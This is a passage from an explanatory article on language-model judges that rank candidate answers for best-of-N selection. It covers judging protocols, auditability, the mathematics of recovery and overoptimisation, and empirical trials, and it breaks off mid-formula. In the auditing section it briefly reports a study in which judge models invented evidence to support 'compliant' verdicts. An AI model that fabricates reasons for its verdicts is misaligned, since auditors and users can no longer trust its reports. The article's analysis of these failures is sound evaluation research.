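# Ranking AI outputs with language model judges, and the difficulty of auditing them

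## How a language model ranks candidate answers, and what an audit would check

A language model judge is a large language model that scores, compares or ranks text, usually text written by another language model. Developers use judges to grade models on benchmarks, to label training data, and for best-of-N selection, in which a system produces N answers to one prompt, a judge evaluates them, and the user receives the highest-ranked one. According to *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of judges for research agents, many evaluation and deployment pipelines work this way. The user rarely learns what the other answers said or why they were rejected. An audit of such a system uses records and tests to check whether its choices serve the operator's stated goal and whether the recorded reasons are the ones that determined those choices.

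### One request, four candidates

A home baker asks an assistant why a sourdough loaf came out dense. The system puts the question to a language model four times. The model draws each word, or part of a word, from a probability distribution, so the four answers differ. Candidate A names the most likely cause, too short a rise, and explains how to check for it next time. B is much longer and lists nine possible causes under neat headings, without indicating which is likely. C names the same cause as A but adds a wrong oven temperature. D recommends a different flour.

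The candidates can also come from different models. In December 2025, the code editor company Cursor added a judge to its product. After several coding agents have all finished the same task, the judge picks the best solution and attaches a comment explaining the choice.

The simplest way to judge the baker's four answers is pointwise scoring. Each call to the judge contains the question, one candidate and an instruction to rate it, say from 1 to 5. Ordinary software then extracts the scores and returns the answer with the highest one. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, writes the rule as i* = argmax S(i), where S(i) is the score of candidate i and ties are broken at random. Suppose A gets 4, B and C get 5, and D gets 3. The software picks randomly between B and C, and the baker gets the wrong oven temperature half the time.

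In a small example from Landesberg, four candidates have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge ties all four, the user gets an answer with an average quality of about 0.74. Suppose A, B, C and D have those qualities, in that order. The scores above leave the baker with a coin toss between B and C, which has an average quality of 0.695, lower than that of a random pick from all four.

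### Pairs, tournaments and lists

In a pairwise comparison the judge reads two candidates side by side and names the better one, or declares a tie. A full round-robin takes N(N−1)/2 calls, because each of the N candidates meets N−1 opponents and every meeting involves two of them. Four candidates need six calls and ten need 45. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, ran this procedure on ten answers per question. A win earned one point and a loss none, and the answer with the most points went through, again with a random draw if several were level. For the baker, the same judge that gave the scores above might return these verdicts:

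| Candidate | Pointwise score | Beats | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | B, C, D | 3 |
| B | 5 | C, D | 2 |
| C | 5 | D | 1 |
| D | 3 | nobody | 0 |

A now wins outright, although it scored below both B and C earlier. One plausible explanation is that B looks thorough on its own, and its lack of a diagnosis is noticeable only next to an answer that has one.

The example is invented, but the conflict is common. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, as a judge and found that its scores and its pairwise verdicts conflicted on 23.32 percent of answer pairs. That count includes pairs where one method gives a tie and the other a winner, so outright reversals are a smaller share. They attributed much of the conflict to the five-point scale, on which two rather different answers can both get a 4. Their fix uses a finer scale and averages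 the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. If the model put 60 percent on 4 and 40 percent on 5, the score would be 4.4. Conflicts fell to 14.89 percent. A finer scale alone may not help much, since Landesberg's judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values.

Judges also tend to favour the answer in one position in the prompt, so careful pipelines run each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, count a win only if the same answer comes out ahead both times, and otherwise a tie. This doubles the baker's six calls to twelve and can change the outcome. If the verdict on A against B flips with the order, and a tie is worth half a point, then A and B both finish on 2.5 and the system again has to choose at random.

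Pairwise verdicts can even run in a circle. Change one result in the table, so that C beats A, and then A, B and C have two wins each. A knockout tournament, which *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) mentions as an alternative to counting votes, needs only N−1 calls and always produces a winner, but here the winner depends entirely on the draw:

- If A meets B and C meets D in the first round, C wins the final.
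- If A meets C and B meets D, B wins.
- If A meets D and B meets C, A wins.

How often a judge's verdicts are inconsistent depends on the judge and on how the pipeline treats repeated verdicts. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that 22 to 23 percent of triples are inconsistent for the small Llama-3.1-8B when the pipeline keeps only the most frequent verdict, and 2 to 3 percent for GPT-4o. True circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, seem to be much rarer. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six models compare 200 school texts and 200 student essays, and the share of pure circles rounded to zero for every model on both sets. In 3.6 to 29.3 percent of triples, the model tied A with B and B with C but gave a clear verdict between A and C. This is less alarming than it sounds, because two differences too small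 to call can add up to one large enough to call. Pointwise scores avoid the problem because numbers always have a consistent order, though that order can be wrong.

Brocai and Becker fit the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, rather than simply counting wins. The model gives each candidate i a strength θ(i) and sets the probability that i beats j at 1/(1 + e^−(θ(i)−θ(j))). Two equally strong candidates each have a 50 percent chance of winning, and a candidate that is stronger by 2 has an 88 percent chance. The fitted strengths are the ones that make the observed verdicts most probable. An upset between nearly equal candidates barely changes the fitted strengths, but a weak candidate beating a strong one is real evidence of an error somewhere.

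In listwise judging, the judge sees all the candidates in one prompt and either picks the best or ranks them all. This takes only one call, but the judge has to keep all the texts distinct at once. None of the judges that Zhou and colleagues tested could do listwise judging, so they used pairwise comparisons and single ratings instead. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does use the listwise format, giving its judge one prompt and four completions and asking it to identify the best.

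So the same model can send the baker answer A, B or C, depending on the protocol, the tournament draw and a random number. An auditor who has the judge's prompt but not the rule for combining verdicts knows only part of how the answer is chosen.

### What sits in the judge's place

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model with evaluation instructions in its prompt. *JudgeStealer* (2026) points out that the criteria are supplied when the judge is used, so the operator can move it to a new task by rewriting them. A reward model learns its criteria from training data made up of pairs of answers in which someone preferred one to the other. It takes a question q and an answer a and returns a single number R(q, a), usually with no text. Sorting answers by that number ranks them, so a reward model can be used wherever a pointwise judge can.

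A fine-tuned judge falls between a prompted judge and a reward model. It reads instructions and can write text, but further training has shaped how it judges. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sources of that training: human verdicts, verdicts from a stronger model such as GPT-4, and, more recently, reinforcement learning that rewards reasoning which ends in the correct verdict. An auditor can read a prompted judge's instructions, but cannot see how the model applies them. With a fine-tuned judge, some of the standard is in training data that the auditor may never see, and with a reward model, nearly all of it is.

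Not every judge writes a rationale, and when one does, it is because someone chose to ask for it. The simplest judge in *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, returns only its preference, while another first answers the question itself and then analyses the two candidates. Zhou and colleagues list critique-writing as a capability of only three of the six judge families they tested.

The amount of computation required often determines which evaluator a system uses. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) describes choosing among parallel attempts by majority vote, by having a second copy of the model check the work, or by a learned scoring function. Anthropic used the scoring function for its best result on a set of hard science questions, with computation equal to 256 samples. Comparing every pair of 256 candidates would take 32,640 calls. Anthropic did not offer selection among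 parallel attempts in the model it released at the time.

### From counting words to asking a model

For years, the standard way to grade machine-written text automatically was to count the words and short phrases it shared with a reference text, as BLEU (2002) and ROUGE (2004) do. Both are explicit metrics, meaning that anyone can read the full scoring rule, rerun it and trace how it produced each score. They work tolerably when all good outputs resemble each other, but they fail on the bread question. If the reference answer contains the word "underproofed", an answer that explains that the dough had too little time to rise gets almost no credit for that explanation, while D gets credit for "loaf" and "flour". BERTScore (2020) handles synonyms better because it compares texts through a small language model, but Li and colleagues still describe such metrics as weak on qualities like helpfulness.

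A 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues made language model judges a standard tool. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from writing to mathematics, collected answers from six models, and had both GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare the answers. On the first part of each question, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the people 85 percent of the time, and the people agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66 and 63 percent. Language model judges spread because human ratings are slow and expensive, open-ended questions have no answer key, and GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other.

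Zheng and colleagues claimed that language model judges have two advantages, scalability and explainability. The evidence for explainability is weaker. When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's judgment. People found it reasonable in 75 percent of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34 percent. GPT-4's explanations can therefore persuade people, but the study did not test whether the explanations match what decided the verdict.

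Its agreement figures also come from comparing models, a different task from choosing an answer for the baker. Suppose model X gives the better answer on 60 percent of prompts and model Y on the other 40, and a judge picks the better answer 70 percent of the time, with random errors. The judge will prefer X on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54 percent of prompts. Over 5,000 prompts, that is more than five standard errors above one half, so the benchmark ranks X first with near certainty. But if the same judge chooses between the two answers for each user, three users in ten get the worse one. Averaging over many prompts removes random errors from a leaderboard, though not a consistent bias, but it can't correct the judge's choice on a single request.

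According to Landesberg, overall agreement with human labels can be an appropriate check for ranking whole models, but it does not validate choices among candidates for one prompt. In the data of Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4's agreement with people also depended on the gap in quality, rising from 70 percent for closely matched models to nearly 100 percent for very unequal ones. Four answers from one model to one question will often be closely matched.

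### What an auditor would ask for

Suppose the baker complains, and someone has to find out why the system sent answer C. If the system is well run, they can get the judge's prompt, the four candidates, the scores or verdicts, the rationale if there was one, and the model's name and version. But there is no readable account of how the model turned the text into a score, no list of how much each feature of C counted, and no general rule on file from which the verdict follows.

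An auditor of any selection method, whether it uses a language model judge or counts words, should be able to reproduce a verdict, trace it to reasons, predict verdicts on new cases, and correct the rule when it is wrong. These four requirements are a reasonable working test rather than an established standard, and a method may meet only some of them.

To reproduce a verdict, an auditor mostly needs good records. Landesberg specifies a dated version of the judge (gpt-5-2025-08-07) and a temperature of 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random. The auditor also needs the order of the candidates and the outcome of any random draw. In *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, Sarkar (2026) had a judge assess financial promotions against British rules. Even with temperature 0 and a fixed random seed, the judge returned output that the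 software could not parse on 7 to 16 percent of the ordinary cases. Sarkar left those cases out of the affected results, but a live system needs a rule for handling them, and the auditor needs to know that rule. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a tamper-evident ledger for events in training, deployment and monitoring, which would cover much of this. However complete the ledger, an auditor cannot rerun a model that its provider has withdrawn.

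It is harder to trace a judge's assessment to its sources. Sarkar calls an assessment auditable if every component of it can be traced to a specific example that a regulator could remove or contest. The paper builds a scorer of this type, which compares a text with stored examples of good and bad practice. Deleting one example and recomputing the score shows exactly how much that example contributed. A language model judge gives a narrative explanation instead. Sarkar's definition is strict and suits the paper's own system, but meeting it can mean lower accuracy. The versions of the scorer that compared texts by meaning performed at chance on the ordinary cases, while the judge got 74 percent right on one rule and 96 percent on the other.

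A less strict standard would accept a written rationale as the trace. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems, holds that "a decision is only as auditable as its stated basis", and it checks whether the stated assessments match the applicant's résumé. It adds that a match does not establish what the model computed internally. *The Stability Trap* (2026), which examined judges that check whether outputs follow instructions, found that they often invented evidence to support a verdict of "compliant". Such a judge can pass a reproducibility test by returning the same verdict on every run, even if its reasons are false. When Cursor's users asked a version of the tracing question, a staff member replied that the judge analyses the logic of each solution and explores the codebase to confirm it is correct, and that it does not specifically optimise for code size, style or cost. The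 reply describes what the judge is meant to assess, but does not explain why one particular solution won.

Suppose the auditor cuts B down to four lines and wants to predict whether it would still score 5. Anyone could work this out in advance from an explicit metric, but with a judge the only sure way to find out is to run it again, and the result covers only that case. A rationale can help if it holds beyond the case it came from. For example, if the judge wrote that A won because it named the likely cause, then answers that name the cause should generally beat otherwise similar answers that do not. The auditor can write such pairs and check whether the judge ranks them as predicted. If it does not, the rationale is wrong, at least as a general account of how the judge chooses.

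Correcting an error means changing the rule and knowing what else that change affects. With a scoring program, the operator edits a line and reruns the old cases. The operator of a prompted judge can add a sentence telling it to penalise wrong temperatures, but *JudgeStealer* notes that such judges may be sensitive to wording, so the new sentence may also shift verdicts on answers that don't mention temperature. The operator would have to rerun a large set of old cases to find out. A reward model has no sentence to edit, so its operator has to find or make new training data.

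Meeting the four demands doesn't show that the choices are good. That requires a separate measurement against reference labels, which are quality labels that a study treats as correct. For example, a rule that always delivers the longest answer meets all four demands, and it would send the baker answer B every time.

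## What the mathematics of picking the top-scored answer implies

People usually check a judge against reference labels by computing one correlation over a whole dataset. Suppose the dataset holds four fairly good answers to the bread question and four poor answers to a hard question about tax law. If a judge gives every bread answer 80 and every tax answer 30, its scores will correlate almost perfectly with the labels, but it cannot choose between answers to the same question.

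### Agreement between prompts and within them

Landesberg separates the two abilities by splitting each score into the average for its prompt and the candidate's deviation from that average. With x for the prompt, i for the candidate, S for the judge's score and O for the reference label:

S(x,i) = μS(x) + εS(x,i)

O(x,i) = μO(x) + εO(x,i)

Best-of-N selection compares candidates for a single prompt. They all share the same μS(x), so it drops out, and only the deviations affect the choice. The overall correlation mixes both parts, as the law of total covariance shows:

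Cov(S,O) = Cov(μS, μO) + E[Cov(S,O | x)]

The first term is large when the judge gives higher average scores to prompts that received better answers, and the second is large when it gives higher scores to the better answers within a prompt. Dividing their sum by the standard deviations of the scores and labels gives a weighted sum of two correlations, one between prompt averages and one between deviations from those averages. The latter is the within-prompt correlation, and its weight is √(wS × wO), where wS is the share of the variance in scores that lies within prompts and wO is the same share for labels.

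In Landesberg's main dataset, those shares were 26 percent for the judge and 19 percent for the labels, so the weight is only 0.22. The overall correlation was 0.47 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.27, so the ability to choose contributed about 0.06 of the 0.47. The overall correlation would still have been about 0.41 if the judge's deviations had been pure noise, and about 0.63 if they had tracked the labels perfectly, so differences in the ability to choose can move it only within that fairly narrow range.

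Recovery is the measure that matters. It is the share of the possible gain over random choice that a judge's selections achieve. Landesberg sketches a proof that any overall correlation strictly between 0 and 1 is compatible with any recovery from 0 to 100 percent. Rescaling the scores with a strictly increasing function can bring them closer to the labels and raise the overall correlation, but it doesn't change which candidate scores highest, so recovery stays the same.

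### How much a judge can gain

For one prompt, suppose that quality varies among candidates with mean m and standard deviation s, and that quality and score are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Let z(i) be candidate i's score, measured in standard deviations from the mean score. Then

O(i) = m + ρ·s·z(i) + error,

where the error averages zero whatever the score. The system delivers the candidate with the largest z, so its expected quality is

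m + ρ·s·c(N),

where c(N) is the expected maximum of N independent standard normal draws. It is 1.03 for N = 4, 1.77 for N = 16 and 2.34 for N = 64, and for large N it grows roughly as √(2 log N), which is slow.

A perfect judge has ρ = 1 and gains s·c(N). Recovery is the actual judge's gain divided by the perfect judge's gain, so s·c(N) cancels. Under these assumptions, recovery therefore equals ρ, the within-prompt correlation, for any number of candidates.

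Adding candidates does little to make up for a weak judge. If the answers have a spread of 0.1, roughly that of the baker's four answers, a perfect judge choosing among four gains 0.103. A judge with ρ = 0.27 gains 0.028 from four candidates and 0.048 from sixteen. It would need about 8,500 candidates to match the perfect judge's gain from four.

Li (2026), in *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*, writes the gain as c(N)·s²/√(s² + σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the judge's scores. This is the same formula, because s/√(s² + σ²) is the correlation between quality and a score made of quality plus noise. It shows more clearly than the first version that similarity between candidates reduces the gain in two ways, because there is less quality difference to exploit and the judge's scores distinguish the candidates less reliably. If s starts equal to σ and then halves, the gain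 falls by about two thirds.

The winning score also overestimates the winner's quality on average, because an answer can win through lucky noise as well as merit. When quality and noise vary equally, half of the winner's apparent lead is luck. An operator who reports the average score of delivered answers therefore overstates their quality, and the overstatement grows with N.

The equality between recovery and correlation requires scores without ties and errors without heavy tails. Landesberg's judge tied about two thirds of pairs, and its recovery was 21 percent instead of the predicted 27. In a simulation with the noise held fixed, recovery fell from 57.6 percent on a continuous scale to 54.9 percent with 20 score levels and 40.8 percent with five. Having only 20 levels is probably not the main problem, since the simulated loss is under three points, although Landesberg calls the 20-level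 scale a meaningful bottleneck. The equality is a reasonable rule of thumb. Its predictions were within six points for all five judges in one of Landesberg's comparisons, but missed by about 12 and 24 points on two other datasets.

Noise with heavier tails reduces the gain further. Li proves that with Gumbel noise, whose upper tail is heavier than a normal distribution's, the gain levels off as the number of candidates grows. If quality is normally distributed, the limit is s²/b, where b is the scale of the noise. For still heavier tails, Li cites a 2024 theorem by Kwa and colleagues, in which the expected quality of answers scoring above a threshold falls back to the average as the threshold rises. In that limit, a very high score indicates a large scoring error rather than a better answer. Li notes that the theorem concerns thresholds and does not prove the same result for the top-scored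 of N candidates.

### How selection concentrates flaws

A judge that scores from 0 to 100 cannot make an unbounded error, but always giving the top score to answers with a particular flaw has much the same effect. Suppose one in ten answers to a baker's question about bread gives a precise but wrong oven temperature, and the judge favors precision so strongly that it always ranks such answers first. The baker then gets a sound answer only if all N candidates are sound. If a fraction p of candidates have the flaw, so do 1 − (1 − p)^N of delivered answers. At p = 0.1, that is 34 percent for N = 4 and 81 percent for N = 16.

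If the judge always ranked the flaw last, the baker would see it only when all four candidates had it, or once in 10,000 requests. An auditor who reads randomly chosen candidates finds the flaw in 10 percent of them, whether the judge ranks it first or last. If a flaw occurs in one candidate per thousand and the judge always ranks it first, it appears in 23 percent of delivered answers at N = 256, but an auditor who reads 200 random candidates has an 82 percent chance of missing it. Auditors therefore have to sample delivered answers, at the N the system uses.

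A flaw can become more common even if the judge overrates only some of the answers that have it. Suppose 10 percent of candidates have a flaw and the judge scores half of those above all other candidates. The flaw then appears in at least 18 percent of delivered answers at N = 4 and at least 56 percent at N = 16. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses the fact that best-of-N can make an output at most N times as likely as it was among the candidates. A flaw with rate p can therefore reach at most Np of delivered answers, and a bad enough judge comes close to that limit when the flaw is rare.

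Errors scattered at random are less harmful. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system in which the judge only accepts or rejects candidates, and the user gets a random one of those accepted. The probability of success is the probability that the judge accepts at least one candidate, multiplied by the share of accepted candidates that are correct. Generating more candidates raises the first factor and leaves the second unchanged, so it never lowers the success rate but eventually stops improving it. If the judge accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, and the model answers a question correctly 30 percent of the time, success rises from 27 percent with one candidate to 64 percent with four, but cannot exceed 79 percent. On a question that the model answers correctly only 2 percent of the time, the limit is 16 percent, because wrong answers outnumber right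 ones so heavily that they make up most of what the judge accepts.

### When more candidates make the answer worse

They do harm when the judge gains a little from ordinary candidates and loses a lot on a rare flaw. Suppose that the spread is 0.1 and ρ is 0.5 among sound candidates, and that 1 percent of candidates carry a flaw which the judge always ranks first and which makes an answer 0.3 worse than the average sound one. The formulas for gain and for flaws then combine as follows:

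| Candidates (N) | Delivered answers with the flaw | Expected quality, relative to the average sound candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.003 |
| 4 | 4% | +0.038 |
| 8 | 8% | +0.043 |
| 16 | 15% | +0.031 |
| 64 | 47% | −0.081 |

The table shows overoptimisation, also called reward hacking. The winning score keeps rising as the number of candidates grows, but quality peaks at around eight candidates, and at 64 the user would be better off with a random pick.

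The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to produce the "gold" scores. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used those to select answers, and measured how the gold score changed.

They measured the strength of selection by its KL divergence, which compares how likely each answer is to reach the user with how likely the model is to write it. Without ties, the divergence has a simple form. Let u be the winner's position in the score distribution of all possible candidates, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The winner's u has density N·u^(N−1). The average logarithm of that density is log N + (N − 1)·E[log u], and E[log u] is −1/N, so the divergence is

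log N − (N − 1)/N.

The formula gives a divergence of 0.64 at N = 4, 1.84 at N = 16 and about 10 at N = 60,000. If the model often writes the same answer twice, the formula is only an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) presents it as one. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples in which the true divergence levels off while the formula's value keeps rising.

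The expression depends only on N, not on the judge. Ties aside, a judge that prefers the best answer and one that prefers the longest produce the same divergence. The divergence limits how much selection can improve quality, but it doesn't show whether quality improved. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that with normally distributed quality, no selection rule with divergence K can gain more than s·√(2K). At N = 4 this limit is 1.13 s, slightly above the 1.03 s that a perfect judge achieves.

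Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the divergence and α and β are constants fitted for each reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. They chose this form from data with N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their curves turned down at larger d.

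Gao and colleagues also showed that independent normal noise can slow the rise but cannot cause the fall. They attributed the fall mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, which holds for ordinary answers but not for extremely long ones. The curves come from GPT-3-era reward models trained to imitate another reward model, so we can infer little from their constants about a prompted judge today.

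The 2026 experiments by Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 8,192 candidates and between 600 and 300,000 training comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were strictly proportional to that quantity, the 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the peak by about 40 percent. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns.

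### What limits the damage

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on how far best-of-N can fall short of a good comparison model, where earlier work fitted curves. The bound has two terms. The first shrinks roughly as 1/N, because more candidates make it likelier that a good one is among them. The second is √N·ε, up to a constant, where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error over the candidates for one prompt. It grows with N because best-of-N can multiply the probability of any answer by up to N, so the mean squared error over delivered answers is at most N·ε² and the average error is at most √N·ε. For ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the second term is about 0.10 at N = 4 and 0.40 at N = 64, up to the same constant.

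Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows at about this rate, so the bound is not needlessly pessimistic. They add that it may be impossible to know the N at which the harm begins, especially for an individual prompt. Their alternative returns an answer with a probability that depends on how far its score exceeds a threshold, rather than always taking the top score. A separate setting controls how cautious the method is. Its guarantee does not worsen as N grows. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-N rose and then fell, and the alternative avoided the fall.

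Block is also an author of the 2026 reply, which is more favorable to plain best-of-N. Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate, or how often the delivered answer beats a random candidate, and measure the reward model's error by how often it misjudges a pair. By those measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, though it still degrades when N is too large. The disagreement is mostly about what to measure. A win rate counts a narrow loss and a disastrous one the same, which seems acceptable for answers about bread but much less so for answers about drug doses.

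Their remedy is to generate N candidates and deliver a random one from the top N/M by score. A flaw can then be at most M times as common among delivered answers as among candidates, however large N becomes. In the example from the table, picking at random from the top 16 of 64 candidates would cut the share of flawed answers from 47 to 4 percent. Expected quality would be nearly 0.05 above that of the average sound candidate, slightly better than plain best-of-N at its peak. M still needs tuning, but a large N is no longer dangerous.

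Other methods also soften the choice. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies Soft Best-of-n, which can be set anywhere between choosing at random and always taking the top score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a form of pessimism to the scores. On GSM8K, the method's accuracy kept improving with N, while standard best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell.

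### What the formulas leave to measurement

This mathematics can't establish how good a particular judge is, because the correlation, the spread, the error ε and the flaw rate are all inputs. Estimating them requires reference labels for several candidates per prompt, on prompts like those the system will face. An average such as ε is also not enough, because two judges can have the same ε when one makes small errors everywhere and the other is nearly perfect apart from one blind spot. The bound of Huang and colleagues is the same for both, although only the second judge might pick a flawed answer for half the users.

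The formulas also assume that each candidate has one score, and pairwise verdicts that run in a circle do not fit any such score.

A correlation also doesn't show why a judge's scores track quality. One judge may reach ρ = 0.5 on baking questions because it recognises the right diagnosis, another because longer answers happened to be better in the test set. Their expected gains are identical on that test set but differ once the candidates include long answers that are wrong, and an auditor can't predict this from the correlation alone.

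## Trials that measure how well judges pick the best answer

Researchers measure how well a judge chooses by collecting several candidates for each of many prompts, attaching a reference label to every candidate, and comparing the judge's picks with the best candidates available. Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the candidate with the best label. Recovery also depends on how good the judge's pick is when it is not the best, so a pick that is almost as good as the best lowers recovery only slightly but counts as a miss in top-1 accuracy.

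### A judge that captured a fifth of the possible gain

Landesberg ran such a trial on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put questions to anonymous language models. Each prompt had four candidate answers. Two were generated separately by Llama-3.3-70B, a third came from the same model with different standing instructions, and the fourth came from a larger Llama model with 405 billion parameters. The judge, which the paper identifies as GPT-5, scored each answer from 0 to 100.

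These scores had the correlations discussed earlier, 0.47 overall and 0.27 within prompts, and about 67 percent of pairs were tied. At least two candidates shared the top score on 99 percent of prompts, so nearly every choice involved a random draw. The judge picked the best candidate on 31.6 percent of prompts, compared with 25 percent by chance. Recovery was 21.0 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 18.9 to 23.3).

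In the earlier example of four candidates worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random pick is worth 0.7425 on average, so a judge can improve on it by at most 0.1575. A judge that recovers 21 percent of that possible gain adds 0.033, which gives the user an answer worth about 0.776 on average.

Recovery of 21 percent is still higher than one would expect from the top-1 accuracy. If a judge found the best of four candidates 31.6 percent of the time, however far ahead that candidate was, and otherwise chose at random among the other three, its recovery would be (0.316 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 9 percent. The judge must therefore have found the best candidate more often when its lead was large, or picked fairly good answers when it missed, or both.

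Landesberg takes the labels from an earlier project without describing how that project produced them. A companion paper, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), describes what appears to be the same collection of prompts and answers, with labels that are scores from GPT-5, not human votes. If the collections are the same, the trial measured agreement with GPT-5, using a judge that was supposedly the same dated version of GPT-5.

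The main scores may have come from a weaker judge than Landesberg's paper reports, though neither paper confirms this. Landesberg gives the judge's temperature as 0, but Landesberg and Narayan report that this version of GPT-5 did not offer that setting when they ran their experiment. In a pilot on 40 prompts, Landesberg's GPT-5 judge recovered 79.8 percent. The companion paper's judge was the far cheaper GPT-4.1-nano. When Landesberg tested that model separately, its correlations of 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts were close to those in the main study, although it recovered only 2 percent. The trial is therefore weak evidence about GPT-5, but it is still good evidence that a judge with a respectable overall correlation can choose poorly.

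### Stronger judges and easier candidates

Landesberg also had five other judges score the candidates for a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Pairs tied | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 23.8% |
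| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 18.6% |

Recovery is close to the within-prompt correlation, as the formula for normally distributed scores predicts, and well below the overall correlation. In the four-candidate example, a judge with GPT-5.2's recovery would give the user an answer worth about 0.85. If the labels are GPT-5's, some of GPT-5.2's lead may exist because the two models are related.

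Ties account for much of the difference between the top two judges. When Claude Sonnet 4 gave two answers different scores, it put them in the right order 77.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.5 percent for GPT-5.2. But Claude Sonnet 4 tied more than twice as many pairs, and the choice between tied answers was left to chance. Rescaling the scores to match the labels raised the five judges' overall correlations by about 23 percent on average but, as expected, barely changed recovery.

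The choice of candidate answers can affect the results as much as the choice of judge. For each prompt, the Arena data include a fifth answer from a model instructed to be unhelpful. Including those answers raised the main judge's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0 to 67.2 percent, although the judge was no better at telling the four ordinary answers apart.

Recovery rises because avoiding a terrible answer is an easy way to beat a random pick. If a fifth candidate worth 0.20 is added to the four in the example, the average falls to 0.634. A judge that rejects the bad answer and then picks at random among the rest averages 0.7425. This judge recovers 41 percent of the possible gain, even though it cannot choose among the serious candidates. A recovery figure therefore means little without a description of the candidates.

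In many deployed systems, all the candidates come from one model, as the baker's four answers did. Landesberg tested this case by generating four new answers from Llama-3.3-70B to each of 24 prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 as the reference. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2 percent. Twenty-four prompts are too few to estimate recovery precisely, though the result is in the same direction as the larger trial's.

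### Comparing answers side by side

Having the judge compare answers directly can reduce the ties that spoil so many choices. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs. When the judge compared the two answers instead of scoring each separately, ties fell from 60 to 4 percent and recovery, measured here for a choice between two answers, rose from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. On the 3,662 pairs where the separate scores tied but the labels differed, the judge nearly always picked a winner by direct comparison, and 78.5 percent of those picks were correct.

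The judge could apparently tell apart many answers that it had scored the same. However, 500 of the pairs compared an ordinary answer with a deliberately unhelpful one, which inflates the recovery figures. If the separate scores did come from a weaker model, part of the improvement is due to the change of judge.

The advantage of pairwise comparison disappeared when Landesberg had the judges compare every pair among four candidates. Over 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2 percent with separate scores and 12.3 percent with all six comparisons. Over 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 79.8 percent with separate scores and 68.6 percent with comparisons. The comparisons also used more than twice as much text. The deficits could be due to chance in samples of this size, but an improvement as large as the one on the matched pairs would probably have been visible.

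Accuracy on pairs also overstates how well a judge will find the best of many outputs. *Time to REFLECT* reports that judges of research agents were less accurate when they had to pick the one verified run from a group that also held four to seven flawed runs than when they compared it with a single alternative. Some of that drop is expected because the judge has more comparisons to get right. If a judge ranks the verified run above each flawed one 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, it will rank that run above all four flawed runs 66 percent of the time and above all seven 48 percent of the time.

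### Ten older judges on mathematics, code and instructions

Zhou and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks in 2025 with their benchmark JETTS. They used ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters and eight generators (the models that write the candidates) on eight datasets of mathematics, programming and instruction following. Each generator produced ten responses per query, nine by random sampling and one by greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next piece of text.

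A greedy response is often better than a random sample and needs no judge, so Zhou and colleagues made it the baseline. Their measure, normalised helpfulness, is

h = (p_judge − p_greedy) / (p_oracle − p_greedy),

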